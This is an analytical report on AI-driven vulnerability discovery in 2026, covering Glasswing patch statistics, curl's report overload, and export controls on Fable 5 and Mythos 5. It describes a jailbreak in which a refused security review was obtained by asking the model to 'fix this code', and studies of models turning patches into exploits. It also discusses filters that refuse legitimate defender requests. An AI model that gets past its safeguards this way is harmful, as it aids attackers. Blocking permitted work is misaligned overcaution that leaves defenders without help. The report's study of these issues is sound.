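A small effect is plausible because the other developers have not stopped. Suppose Anthropic would have reached a dangerous capability on 1 June and its closest rival on 11 June. If Anthropic delays by six weeks, the rival gets there first, and the capability appears only ten days later. One company's pause can delay the first appearance of a capability by at most that company's lead. Anthropic may also recover some of the lost time, since its researchers can keep improving their methods on smaller models before the main training starts.

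The estimate comes from a model of future progress, so nobody can check it against what would have happened without the delay. It also measures only when the capability arrives. Anthropic's staff still have the full six weeks to make the next model's weights harder to steal, and a successful theft would eliminate the months competitors otherwise need to catch up.

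## What defenders did with early access

Anthropic's chosen partners had Mythos Preview for four to five months before an open-weight model came close to matching it at building exploits. Project Glasswing is the best available test of whether defenders use such a lead, because Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find and the flaws other people fix. But KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source flaws that Anthropic reports itself. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly patches it, the totals leave it out.

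In the first month, about 50 of the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, meaning those rated high or critical on the usual four-step scale. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, put more than five times as many patches as usual into its next release. Anthropic collected these figures from its partners, and outsiders can't check how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed.

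### From suspected flaw to patch

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers. By 22 May 2026 Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic staff, then started checking the serious ones.

| Possible serious flaws in open-source code, 22 May 2026 | Number |
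|---|---|
| Rated serious by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws | 1,587 |
| Real and serious | 1,094 |

About 91% of the checked flaws were real, but only 62% were serious. The model was much better at spotting flaws than at judging their severity. The checkers had got through 28% of the full list. If the rest were similar, the list contained nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

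Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers by then, and maintainers had patched 75. The 530 include some that Anthropic sent unchecked because maintainers asked for them, so the figure should not be read as the next row of the table. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, more than the total it had reported.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most maintainers were still early in the customary 90-day window. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed a few patches. And the maintainers receiving the reports already had more work than they could handle. If the 90-day window was the main reason, the share of reported flaws with a patch should have risen steeply by the autumn.

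Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the May totals for flaws of every severity. The latest totals from Anthropic (2026) are for 2 November:

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
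| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but after May, Anthropic reported between six and seven new flaws for every one that maintainers patched. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the reports, so they weren't ignoring them.

The November share is a little unfair to the maintainers. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 2,096 reported but unfixed flaws in early September and 4,866 by November. More than half of the reports therefore seem to have gone out in the last two months, and those maintainers still had time to fix the flaws.

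A fairer measure counts only the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, for which the 90 days ran out by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches were for these flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them by November. The true share is probably lower, since some of the patches must be for later reports, but it could be higher if many of the early reports were duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that the company stopped counting many duplicates in November, but doesn't say when it had reported them. Still, a lack of time can't explain most of the shortfall.

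Patrick Garrity's later tally for VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is harsher. He counted 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September, and called this a staggering failure. VulnCheck sells data about security flaws, and Garrity counted only ledger entries that Anthropic had marked as fixed. KIberblick compared the two counts and found that the 629 also include flaws with a released fix but an unchanged ledger entry. The larger number is a better measure of repairs, though Anthropic notes that users may not have installed the released patches.

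Garrity also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws Anthropic is credited with finding. He takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attackers would also have used few of the flaws if defenders had found and fixed them first.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026), whose 2016 survey counted foreign encryption products, raised a more basic objection, calling the data "fishy" and complaining that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses this complaint. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a fingerprint of the details early on and the details themselves once the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the company hasn't altered its account. This proves that Anthropic had the finding but doesn't show whether it was important.

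### Mozilla and the volunteers

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got far more out of early access than most open-source projects did. The work started before Glasswing. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how an older model, Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. While Anthropic's researchers were confirming and submitting the first flaw, the model found fifty more ways to crash the browser. Mozilla told the researchers to send everything in bulk, without checking each crash first, and eventually received 112 reports.

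Using Mythos Preview, Mozilla then found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version, Firefox 150. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the model and much better methods for steering models and filtering out false alarms.

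Mozilla employs engineers who know the code, can decide what to fix first and can send fixes to users through automatic updates. That control may matter more than having the best model. In May, Anthropic reported that companies using its scanning product with Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched by November in response to Anthropic's reports. The companies' flaws may have been less serious on average, but Anthropic says the difference arose because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

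Several of those volunteers told Anthropic in May that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. The best record of what they faced comes from curl, a tool for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and games consoles. On 6 May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a scan by Mythos Preview that listed five "confirmed" flaws. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) recounts that after several hours of work, curl's security team was left with one, of low severity. He concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that others in the industry attributed the result to curl's robust security. They have a point, because other AI tools had already prompted two to three hundred bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months.

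The number of reports was a bigger problem than their quality. The curl team refused all vulnerability reports in July so that its members could rest. By October, about ten reports were arriving each day, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026. Two days later, the overload led curl to start handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public and keep only the worst ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hoped that outsiders would share the work, but admitted that the change also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws.

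AI can write a plausible patch quickly, but that saves less time than it seems. Stenberg (2026) explains in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that it takes hours or days to work out whether a report describes a real vulnerability, and that a confirmed one is usually quick to fix. Assessing reports requires the judgement of people who know the code well, and there are few of them.

Anthropic had the same shortage. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 8 October the company had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It therefore launched a scanner that sends findings straight to projects that sign up. These reports no longer wait for Anthropic's review, but the projects' maintainers now have to work through the unchecked findings themselves.

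After curl signed up, it received a single email on 5 November disclosing 45 vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes this as a lot even for a project that had asked for them. Anthropic's analysis rated 44 of them low and one medium. By the time of VulnCheck's article, the curl team had ruled on 25 and accepted six (24%), all of low severity. Anthropic's dashboard gives a rate of 94% for findings that its security firms reviewed, but the firms count a flaw as real even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainers don't think it is worth fixing. They have also reviewed only about 17% of all findings. Curl's rate is more useful to a maintainer deciding whether to spend time on such reports, although a less thoroughly tested project would probably accept more.

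Checking reports before sending them seems to help, though it limits how many anyone can send. KIberblick, which runs a small search for flaws and checks each finding before reporting it, has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects. Both examples come from organisations describing their own work, and both are very small compared with Anthropic's 37,966 possible flaws.

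In August, Anthropic also announced $35 million for open-source security, partly to patch flaws in widely used projects. TNW (2026) reports that the fund consists of credits for using AI models. The models may help with writing and testing patches, but the credits don't give volunteers more free time.

The new scanner also found a flaw serious enough to justify the trouble. Luna Tong of Anthropic, who was using the scanner, reported it on 15 September. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a curl user's machine. Stenberg called it one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The fix came out on 14 October, 29 days after the report, along with 21 other fixes.

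### Fixes that reveal the flaw

The patch gap also limits how much protection early access can provide, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. Turning a fix into an exploit used to take specialists a long time. WannaCry, a computer worm that spread around the world in 2017, appeared 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much Anthropic's models speed up turning a security patch into an exploit. They used 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs websites' code. Each model received a patch and working copies of that part from before and after the fix, but no internet access and no description of the flaw. It first had to crash the old copy without crashing the new one, which showed that it had found the right flaw, and then turn the crash into an exploit that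 ran code of its choosing. It had three attempts at each step.

The second test used 21 patches for the core of Windows. This was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program files. A successful exploit gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

| Result | Firefox, 18 patches | Windows, 21 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, Opus 4.8 | 11 | 15 |
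| Crashes, Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Exploits, Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Exploits, Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |

Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about twelve hours. Half of the Firefox fixes were public for at least 19 days before users received them. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, and the 18 crashes cost about $2,200. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those.

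The test did not include Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that keeps an attack on one part of the browser from spreading. The Windows exploits only help someone who already has an account on the machine. An attacker also has to find targets, get the exploit to them and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless write that a lone operator with no special expertise could now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon. That goes further than their results, since experts built the test setup and the best model failed on more than half of the patches, although eight exploits would be enough for a serious attack.

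In June, few attackers could have repeated this, because Mythos Preview was still restricted. On 29 October, Epoch AI published a study that used the open-weight model GLM-5.3. The researchers gave it security fixes that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits were "one-click", meaning they required very little action from the victim.

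Mozilla has been shortening the gap by moving its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly. If a fix is equally likely to be ready on any day, and goes into the next small update, the average wait falls from about 15 days to three and a half days. That is still far longer than the hour Mythos Preview needed. Most other software is slower. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating large numbers of computers, takes about a week to offer a patch to 90% of them and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

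Some fixes take even longer to reach users. Developers often correct a flaw in the newest version of their code and forget to copy the fix into older versions that people still run. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) explains that these omissions used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. jyn, a blogger who wrote about the danger of GLM-5.3 Flash soon after its release, thinks installing fixes is harder than writing them. Critical systems often need an in-person visit or a carefully staged update, and a patched version of Linux doesn't help a power grid that runs on Windows Server 2012.

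An attacker may not need the patch to find the flaw it fixes. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found an unpublished flaw well before the patch was public, although he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. Preparing a fix in private becomes riskier if a careless remark in a chat room can reveal enough for someone to find the flaw.

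This came close to happening on a huge scale in October. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI's and Google's models, as The Next Web reported. But word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before sites installed the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Stenberg upgraded PHP on his blog that week while sorting through curl's reports.

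By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. SC Media UK reported no mass attack by then. Defenders had found the flaws first and had patches ready within days of the leak, so early discovery probably prevented much harm. The outcome also depended on who ran the site. The BBC has staff who can restrict a website at short notice, but a small charity may not notice for months that it needs an update, and five days without a mass attack are little evidence of what happens to its site later.

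### Will the flaws run out?

Anthropic hopes that important code will eventually be "hardened far better than it is today". A few months of intensive repair can leave programs permanently safer if they contain a limited number of serious flaws. But if new flaws appear as quickly as people fix the old ones, defenders have to keep repairing indefinitely, and a head start only helps them fix the first batch.

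Firefox offers some support for the hopeful view. CryptoSlate's headline mentions a 20-year-old bug, which Mozilla only has to fix once. The burst of repairs in April may have cleared a backlog dating back to the browser's early days. Stenberg wrote in May that new bugs in curl were slowly getting harder to find, because earlier AI tools had already caught the easy ones.

But curl also provides the best evidence against it. Mythos Preview's report in May listed no memory-safety flaws, which are mistakes in how a program handles the computer's memory. The serious flaw that Tong reported four months later was of this kind. Either the first scan missed it or a programmer added it afterwards, and neither is encouraging. By October, Stenberg saw no end to the reports. He described AI tools trying an almost infinite number of combinations of curl's options and treating every oddity as a vulnerability.

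Most of those oddities are harmless, though. Stenberg thinks many of the newly reported flaws have almost no chance of causing trouble in practice. Before the one in October, curl had published only two high-severity flaws since 2021. So serious flaws may be rare enough to fix even if minor ones are practically endless, at least in a program that people have tested for decades.

Readers of Schneier's blog argued about the same question in September. One asked how long a project would have to work only on security fixes before people could repair flaws as fast as the models found them. Another, Clive Robinson, replied that this might never happen, because nobody knows what new kinds of attack will appear and any change to a program, including a security fix, can introduce a new flaw.

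A simple calculation shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose a program has *S* serious flaws, and each month its developers find and fix a fraction *f* of them and introduce *a* new ones. The number of flaws levels off when *fS = a*, or *S = a/f*. A program that starts with 200 flaws, fixes 10% of them a month and adds five will end up with about 50. If the developers also scan new code before releasing it and let through only one new flaw a month, it will end up with about ten. Scanning helps a lot in the first months, but after that the result depends mostly on how careful people are with new code.

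This assumes that the developers can fix flaws as fast as the scanner finds them. If a volunteer team has time to fix only four serious flaws a month and introduces five more, the number of unfixed flaws keeps growing, however good the model is.

Comparing independent searches would give a better estimate of how many flaws are left. If two teams each find 100 flaws in a program and 50 are the same, the program probably contains about 200 that such searches can find. If only five are the same, it probably contains about 2,000. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger can't be used this way because they are mostly repeats within the company's own search. Two teams using similar models would also tend to find the same easy flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

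Xiao and colleagues favour reducing the number of flaws in software, for example by rewriting critical parts of programs in languages such as Rust that prevent most memory mistakes. Stenberg agrees that such a language would probably have prevented curl's serious flaw in September, but he refuses to rewrite curl. He expects a rewrite to take very long and introduce many new problems, and curl runs on more kinds of computer than Rust does. His team is instead gradually changing how curl tracks its transfers so that this particular mistake becomes harder to make.

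## When a restriction cuts off defenders

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a model that most people couldn't use. In June 2026 a government order took the newest version away from them as well. Rules on hacking tools often restrict defenders too, because finding a flaw takes much the same work whether the goal is to exploit it or repair it. Security researchers had already spent years fighting an earlier such rule.

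### The controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, has about forty member countries. They agree on a list of weapons and dual-use goods, and each country controls its own exports. In December 2013 they added to the list tools for "intrusion software", which roughly means programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or run somebody else's instructions. The Washington Times (2015) described the aim as limiting the flow of spyware to repressive regimes.

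Wassenaar Arrangement members controlled what helps people create, deliver or operate intrusion software, including technical know-how, but not the intrusion software itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed an American version of these controls. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, an American would usually have needed a licence to share such know-how with a foreign person. Under the deemed-export rule, that person could be a colleague in the same office.

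Researchers objected that this described their own work. To convince a software maker that a flaw is real, a researcher often builds a proof of concept, which exploits the flaw without doing damage. Attackers use the same tools. Suppose a researcher in Boston wants to send a Taiwanese manufacturer a demonstration of a flaw in its routers. If that requires a licence that takes six weeks, the routers stay vulnerable for six weeks longer, while a criminal who finds the same flaw can exploit it without applying for a licence.

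Dartmouth College security researcher Bratus (2015) told BIS that its draft was overbroad and vague, and that its attempts to clarify the wording hadn't helped. EFF pointed out that the British version of the same agreement did not restrict fuzzing or the reporting of flaws. Some of the trouble therefore came from careless drafting in Washington. Katie Moussouris, who served on the US expert group that later renegotiated the controls, also blames the 2013 text. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on the website of her company, Luta Security, she writes that the text inadvertently covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

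Officials dropped the draft in July 2015 and promised a second one. That December, more than a hundred members of Congress asked the White House to intervene, and the government later decided to renegotiate the controls themselves. The other Wassenaar members agreed in 2017 to exempt vulnerability disclosure and incident response. BIS did not publish a new rule until October 2021, when it included a licence exception for cybersecurity exports. The Federal Register text (2021) describes the exception as covering most destinations, but DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) argues that it depended so heavily on the facts of each case that it would help with only a narrow set of transactions. BIS later delayed the rule's starting date to 7 March 2022 (Mohawk Global, 2022).

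Turning the agreement into a working American rule took more than eight years. The 2015 draft never took effect, so nobody can say how much harm it would have done. The slow procedure at least gave researchers time to object, whereas the June 2026 order took effect on the day Anthropic received it.

### Four days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, and a few Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer.

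Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies'.

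Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials. At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to a person close to Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

| 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
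|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | About 100 US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, with a stricter filter | The same organisations, with others to follow |

### "Fix this code"

Anthropic privately showed Amazon's report to Moussouris, whose Luta Security post is the most detailed public description of it. According to her, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but when they then asked it to "fix this code", it did. They turned its output into scripts that test whether the patches work, which took several manual steps.

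Such scripts can be close to exploits, since one way to test a patch is to try the attack and see if it still works. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company then gave the same task to eight other models, and all eight, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

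Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, similarly distinguished Fable from Mythos in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He said that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and ask for all its security bugs. Amazon had not claimed that anyone could. He also said that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack.

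If this is right, taking Fable offline did not deny attackers anything that Amazon had demonstrated. But Anthropic chose the outside expert and ran the comparison itself. The comparison also covers only what the technique had produced so far, and a more persistent user might have got further.

### Why officials acted

Officials mostly gave their reasons anonymously. One told Axios that models at Mythos's level or above had to go through the administration so it could make sure the government's own security apparatus was hardened enough, and that no other company's model was above that bar. This partly answers the objection that eight weaker models could do the same thing, because officials were worried about what a similar trick might get out of a much stronger model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) went further,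 reporting that the workaround had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Neither Moussouris's account nor Anthropic's supports that, and the government has not published evidence for it.

Officials were also worried about who was already using Mythos. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), they had learned a few weeks earlier that Anthropic had given access to a foreign company they believed had ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and they had threatened export controls then. Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) reported that suspected Chinese access was part of the reason for the June order. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised it in their talks about the jailbreak. A person close to the company said it had cut off the customer as soon as the government asked.

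The two sides disagree most about how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Dario Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak. A White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", in a Politico report relayed by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. People close to Anthropic said that the government gave no details in its first call, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

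They also disagree about whether the government had agreed to the release. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government early, and officials regarded Fable as its first test. A person close to Anthropic said that the company had given notice of the release several times and that the government did not object. Two days later the company went further and said it had received explicit approval.

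The government had a reasonable case for pausing Fable for a few days. It had learned on a Thursday that someone had bypassed the model's safeguards, and Anthropic considered the unrestricted version too dangerous for the public. Officials couldn't know by Friday how far the bypass went. But the bypass doesn't justify withdrawing Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Suspected Chinese access might have justified that withdrawal, but Anthropic had apparently already removed the suspected customer.

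Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe release. It wanted that power to come from a law with a transparent and fair process, and warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases if the same standard applied to every developer.

### The legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department sends such letters fairly often, usually about sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says this type of letter is not new, but calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

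Mayer Brown examined the two sources of authority that the letter cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that risk reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for that worry. But the rule concerns particular countries, while the order covered every foreign person, including Canadian and British engineers.

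It was also unclear exactly what the order controlled. An earlier AI rule, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce, covered model weights, but Lutnick's letter treated the model itself as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter named no such item. The letter also treated remote use as an export, contrary to BIS's earlier opinions. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS the power to control remote use, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS didn't already have it.

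Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He also thought it might conflict with the First Amendment, given the earlier rulings on published code. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order soon afterwards, which left the company little to ask the court for, much as the January 2000 rules had done in Bernstein's case.

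### Who lost access

The NSA, which had been using the latest version of Mythos, was among those affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Herrera and Nolan, citing a *Washington Post* report, write that the agency had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no quick way to check anyone's nationality, so it shut off everybody. It isn't obvious why the company couldn't have kept a separate service running for an agency that employs only US citizens.

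Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, but the immediate damage to defence was probably small. They had had the model for only three days, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so partners could presumably return to the older Mythos Preview. Nobody has publicly identified a flaw that stayed open, or an attack that succeeded, because of the interruption.

The protesters worried more about what might come next. On 14 June, Stamos and other security leaders published an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", SC Media reported. Nearly 150 people had signed it by 16 June. Stamos complained in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research".

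The signatories argued that programmers and security teams need AI to repair both new code and decades of old code faster than adversaries can attack it. Among other things, they wanted regulators to consult industry and academia, make new AI rules through a democratic process, enforce them openly and give companies time to fix problems (Defense One, 2026). Only Moussouris seems to have read Amazon's paper, so the others couldn't judge the government's evidence and objected to the procedure and the likely effect on defenders.

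Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, made the usual objection that criminals don't care about export rules. He told *Fortune* that he had just used a weaker Claude model in a demonstration to "completely ransomware a machine". The demonstration supports his point that attackers still have capable tools when the newest models are withdrawn. It also gives officials a reason to distrust a developer's safeguards.

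### The terms of withdrawal

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. About 100 organisations got the model back. The exemption, which came two weeks after the broad rule, showed that the government could write a narrower one. Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely, citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models.

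In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research, and it began monitoring jailbreak reports around the clock. Some of this extended existing work, since the company had already been letting government testers examine its models for nearly two years. Miller noted on the day of the withdrawal that it wasn't clear which changes had persuaded officials.

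The company also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four questions:

1. How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
2. How many kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How little work does it take to turn the result into an attack?
4. How easily can someone find the technique?

By Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first three questions but high on the fourth, because "fix this code" is one of the first things a programmer would type. An agreed scale might have let both sides argue on 12 June about something other than whether the company was taking the matter seriously. It wouldn't have settled the dispute if the government doubted the company's answer to the first question.

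### What the eighteen days gained

The order did not delay attackers who wanted to do what Amazon's researchers had done, because they could use any of the eight other models. It might have delayed, by eighteen days at most, someone who was about to discover a much worse jailbreak, but there is no public sign that anyone was. According to Anthropic's paraphrase of their findings, the government's testers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Officials did not have those results on the first day.

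The official who spoke to Axios wanted government systems hardened before models like Mythos spread. Nobody has reported which systems agencies hardened during those eighteen days. That was barely enough time to write patches, let alone install them. The NSA also had no access to Mythos 5 for much of that time.

The lasting gains are the filter and the closer arrangements for testing. Anthropic could have made both changes while Fable stayed online. Officials would answer that it made them only under pressure. That is plausible, since a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company initially didn't consider the jailbreak a real issue. However, the filter doesn't prevent anything Amazon had demonstrated, because it passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the eight models that could produce the same exploit demonstration. The filter can help only by blocking things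 that Fable can do and Opus 4.8 can't.

Five Democratic U.S. senators (2026) complained in August that the episode had made American models look unreliable. They wrote that the share price of a Chinese AI company on the US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the order. If they meant Z.ai, its release of GLM-5.2 the next day could explain much of the rise. Their argument about reliability is more convincing and resembles Reinsch's. A foreign ministry that might lose its model on a Friday evening has a reason to buy elsewhere, even after the controls end.

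The senators accepted that the government may need to restrict some models. They asked what standard a model has to fail, which officials decide, how a company can appeal, and how the administration would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. They gave the administration 30 days to answer.

### Choosing who gets in

Anthropic originally chose its Mythos partners by how much other people depended on them. The first twelve were American technology and financial companies whose systems supported critical infrastructure. It then added about 40 American software companies after consulting US security agencies. Foreign governments and businesses were also asking for access so they could secure their own code. In the spring Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials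 that it had added about 50 more. If no organisation appears twice, the total is a little over 200.

One of the late additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. News reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was "no basis" for linking it to China. The *Post* reported that the growing list damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic.

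The agencies had a point that adding partners raises the risk of a leak. If each partner has a 0.5% chance of letting an outsider use the model during a six-month head start, the chance of at least one leak is about 22% with 50 partners (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) and about 65% with 210. But such a leak is much less serious than a theft of the weights, because the developer can cut off the account when it notices. The additional partners also repair software that the first 50 don't maintain, so a short list leaves more code unexamined.

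Foreign defenders waited the longest. The exemption of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 only for American organisations, and when the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over its international partners. A bank in Seoul or a power company in Poland runs much of the same software as an American one, but may also depend on local programs that no American partner has reason to check.

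American agencies didn't all have access either. Nextgov described the government's rollout of Mythos as sometimes rocky, including for a key cybersecurity agency that seemed an obvious candidate to use it. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) had already asked Cairncross on 13 May to expand controlled access for trusted defenders and to plan for the large number of reports that AI would produce.

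Choosing partners by their importance to everyone else also leaves out small organisations almost by definition. A rural water utility, for example, doesn't write software that others use. It benefits when its suppliers are partners, but IAPS found that the big makers of industrial control equipment did not appear to be among the early ones.

OpenAI's tiered registration had let in more defenders, but with GPT-5.6 the company moved closer to Anthropic's approach. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model first to a small group of partners, and it told the government who they were. OpenAI called this a short-term step and said it didn't want such reviews to become the default. By the end of June, the administration was therefore involved in choosing the first users of new models from both companies. The senators objected that the requirements for joining such a list weren't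 public, which makes it hard for defenders to know how to qualify.

### When safeguards refuse honest work

Defenders who aren't on a list have to use the public model, whose filters can't detect why somebody wants to find a flaw. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and security professionals were joking about the refusals on launch day.

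A filter's safety margin mostly affects honest users because there are so many more of them. Suppose a model receives a million requests about security in a week, and 1,000 come from attackers. A filter that blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and 5% of everyone else's stops 990 attacks and 49,950 legitimate requests, so about 98% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. If the developer widens the margin to catch five more attacks, and the share of legitimate requests blocked rises from 5% to 8%, the filter refuses almost 30,000 more requests from defenders.

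Moussouris had predicted that nobody could fix the behaviour in Amazon's report without making the model worse for defence. Anthropic blocked it, but admitted the new filter would stop more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The switch to Opus 4.8 reduces the disruption, since a programmer with a simple bug still gets an answer, but it helps least with difficult flaws, where a defender would want the stronger model.

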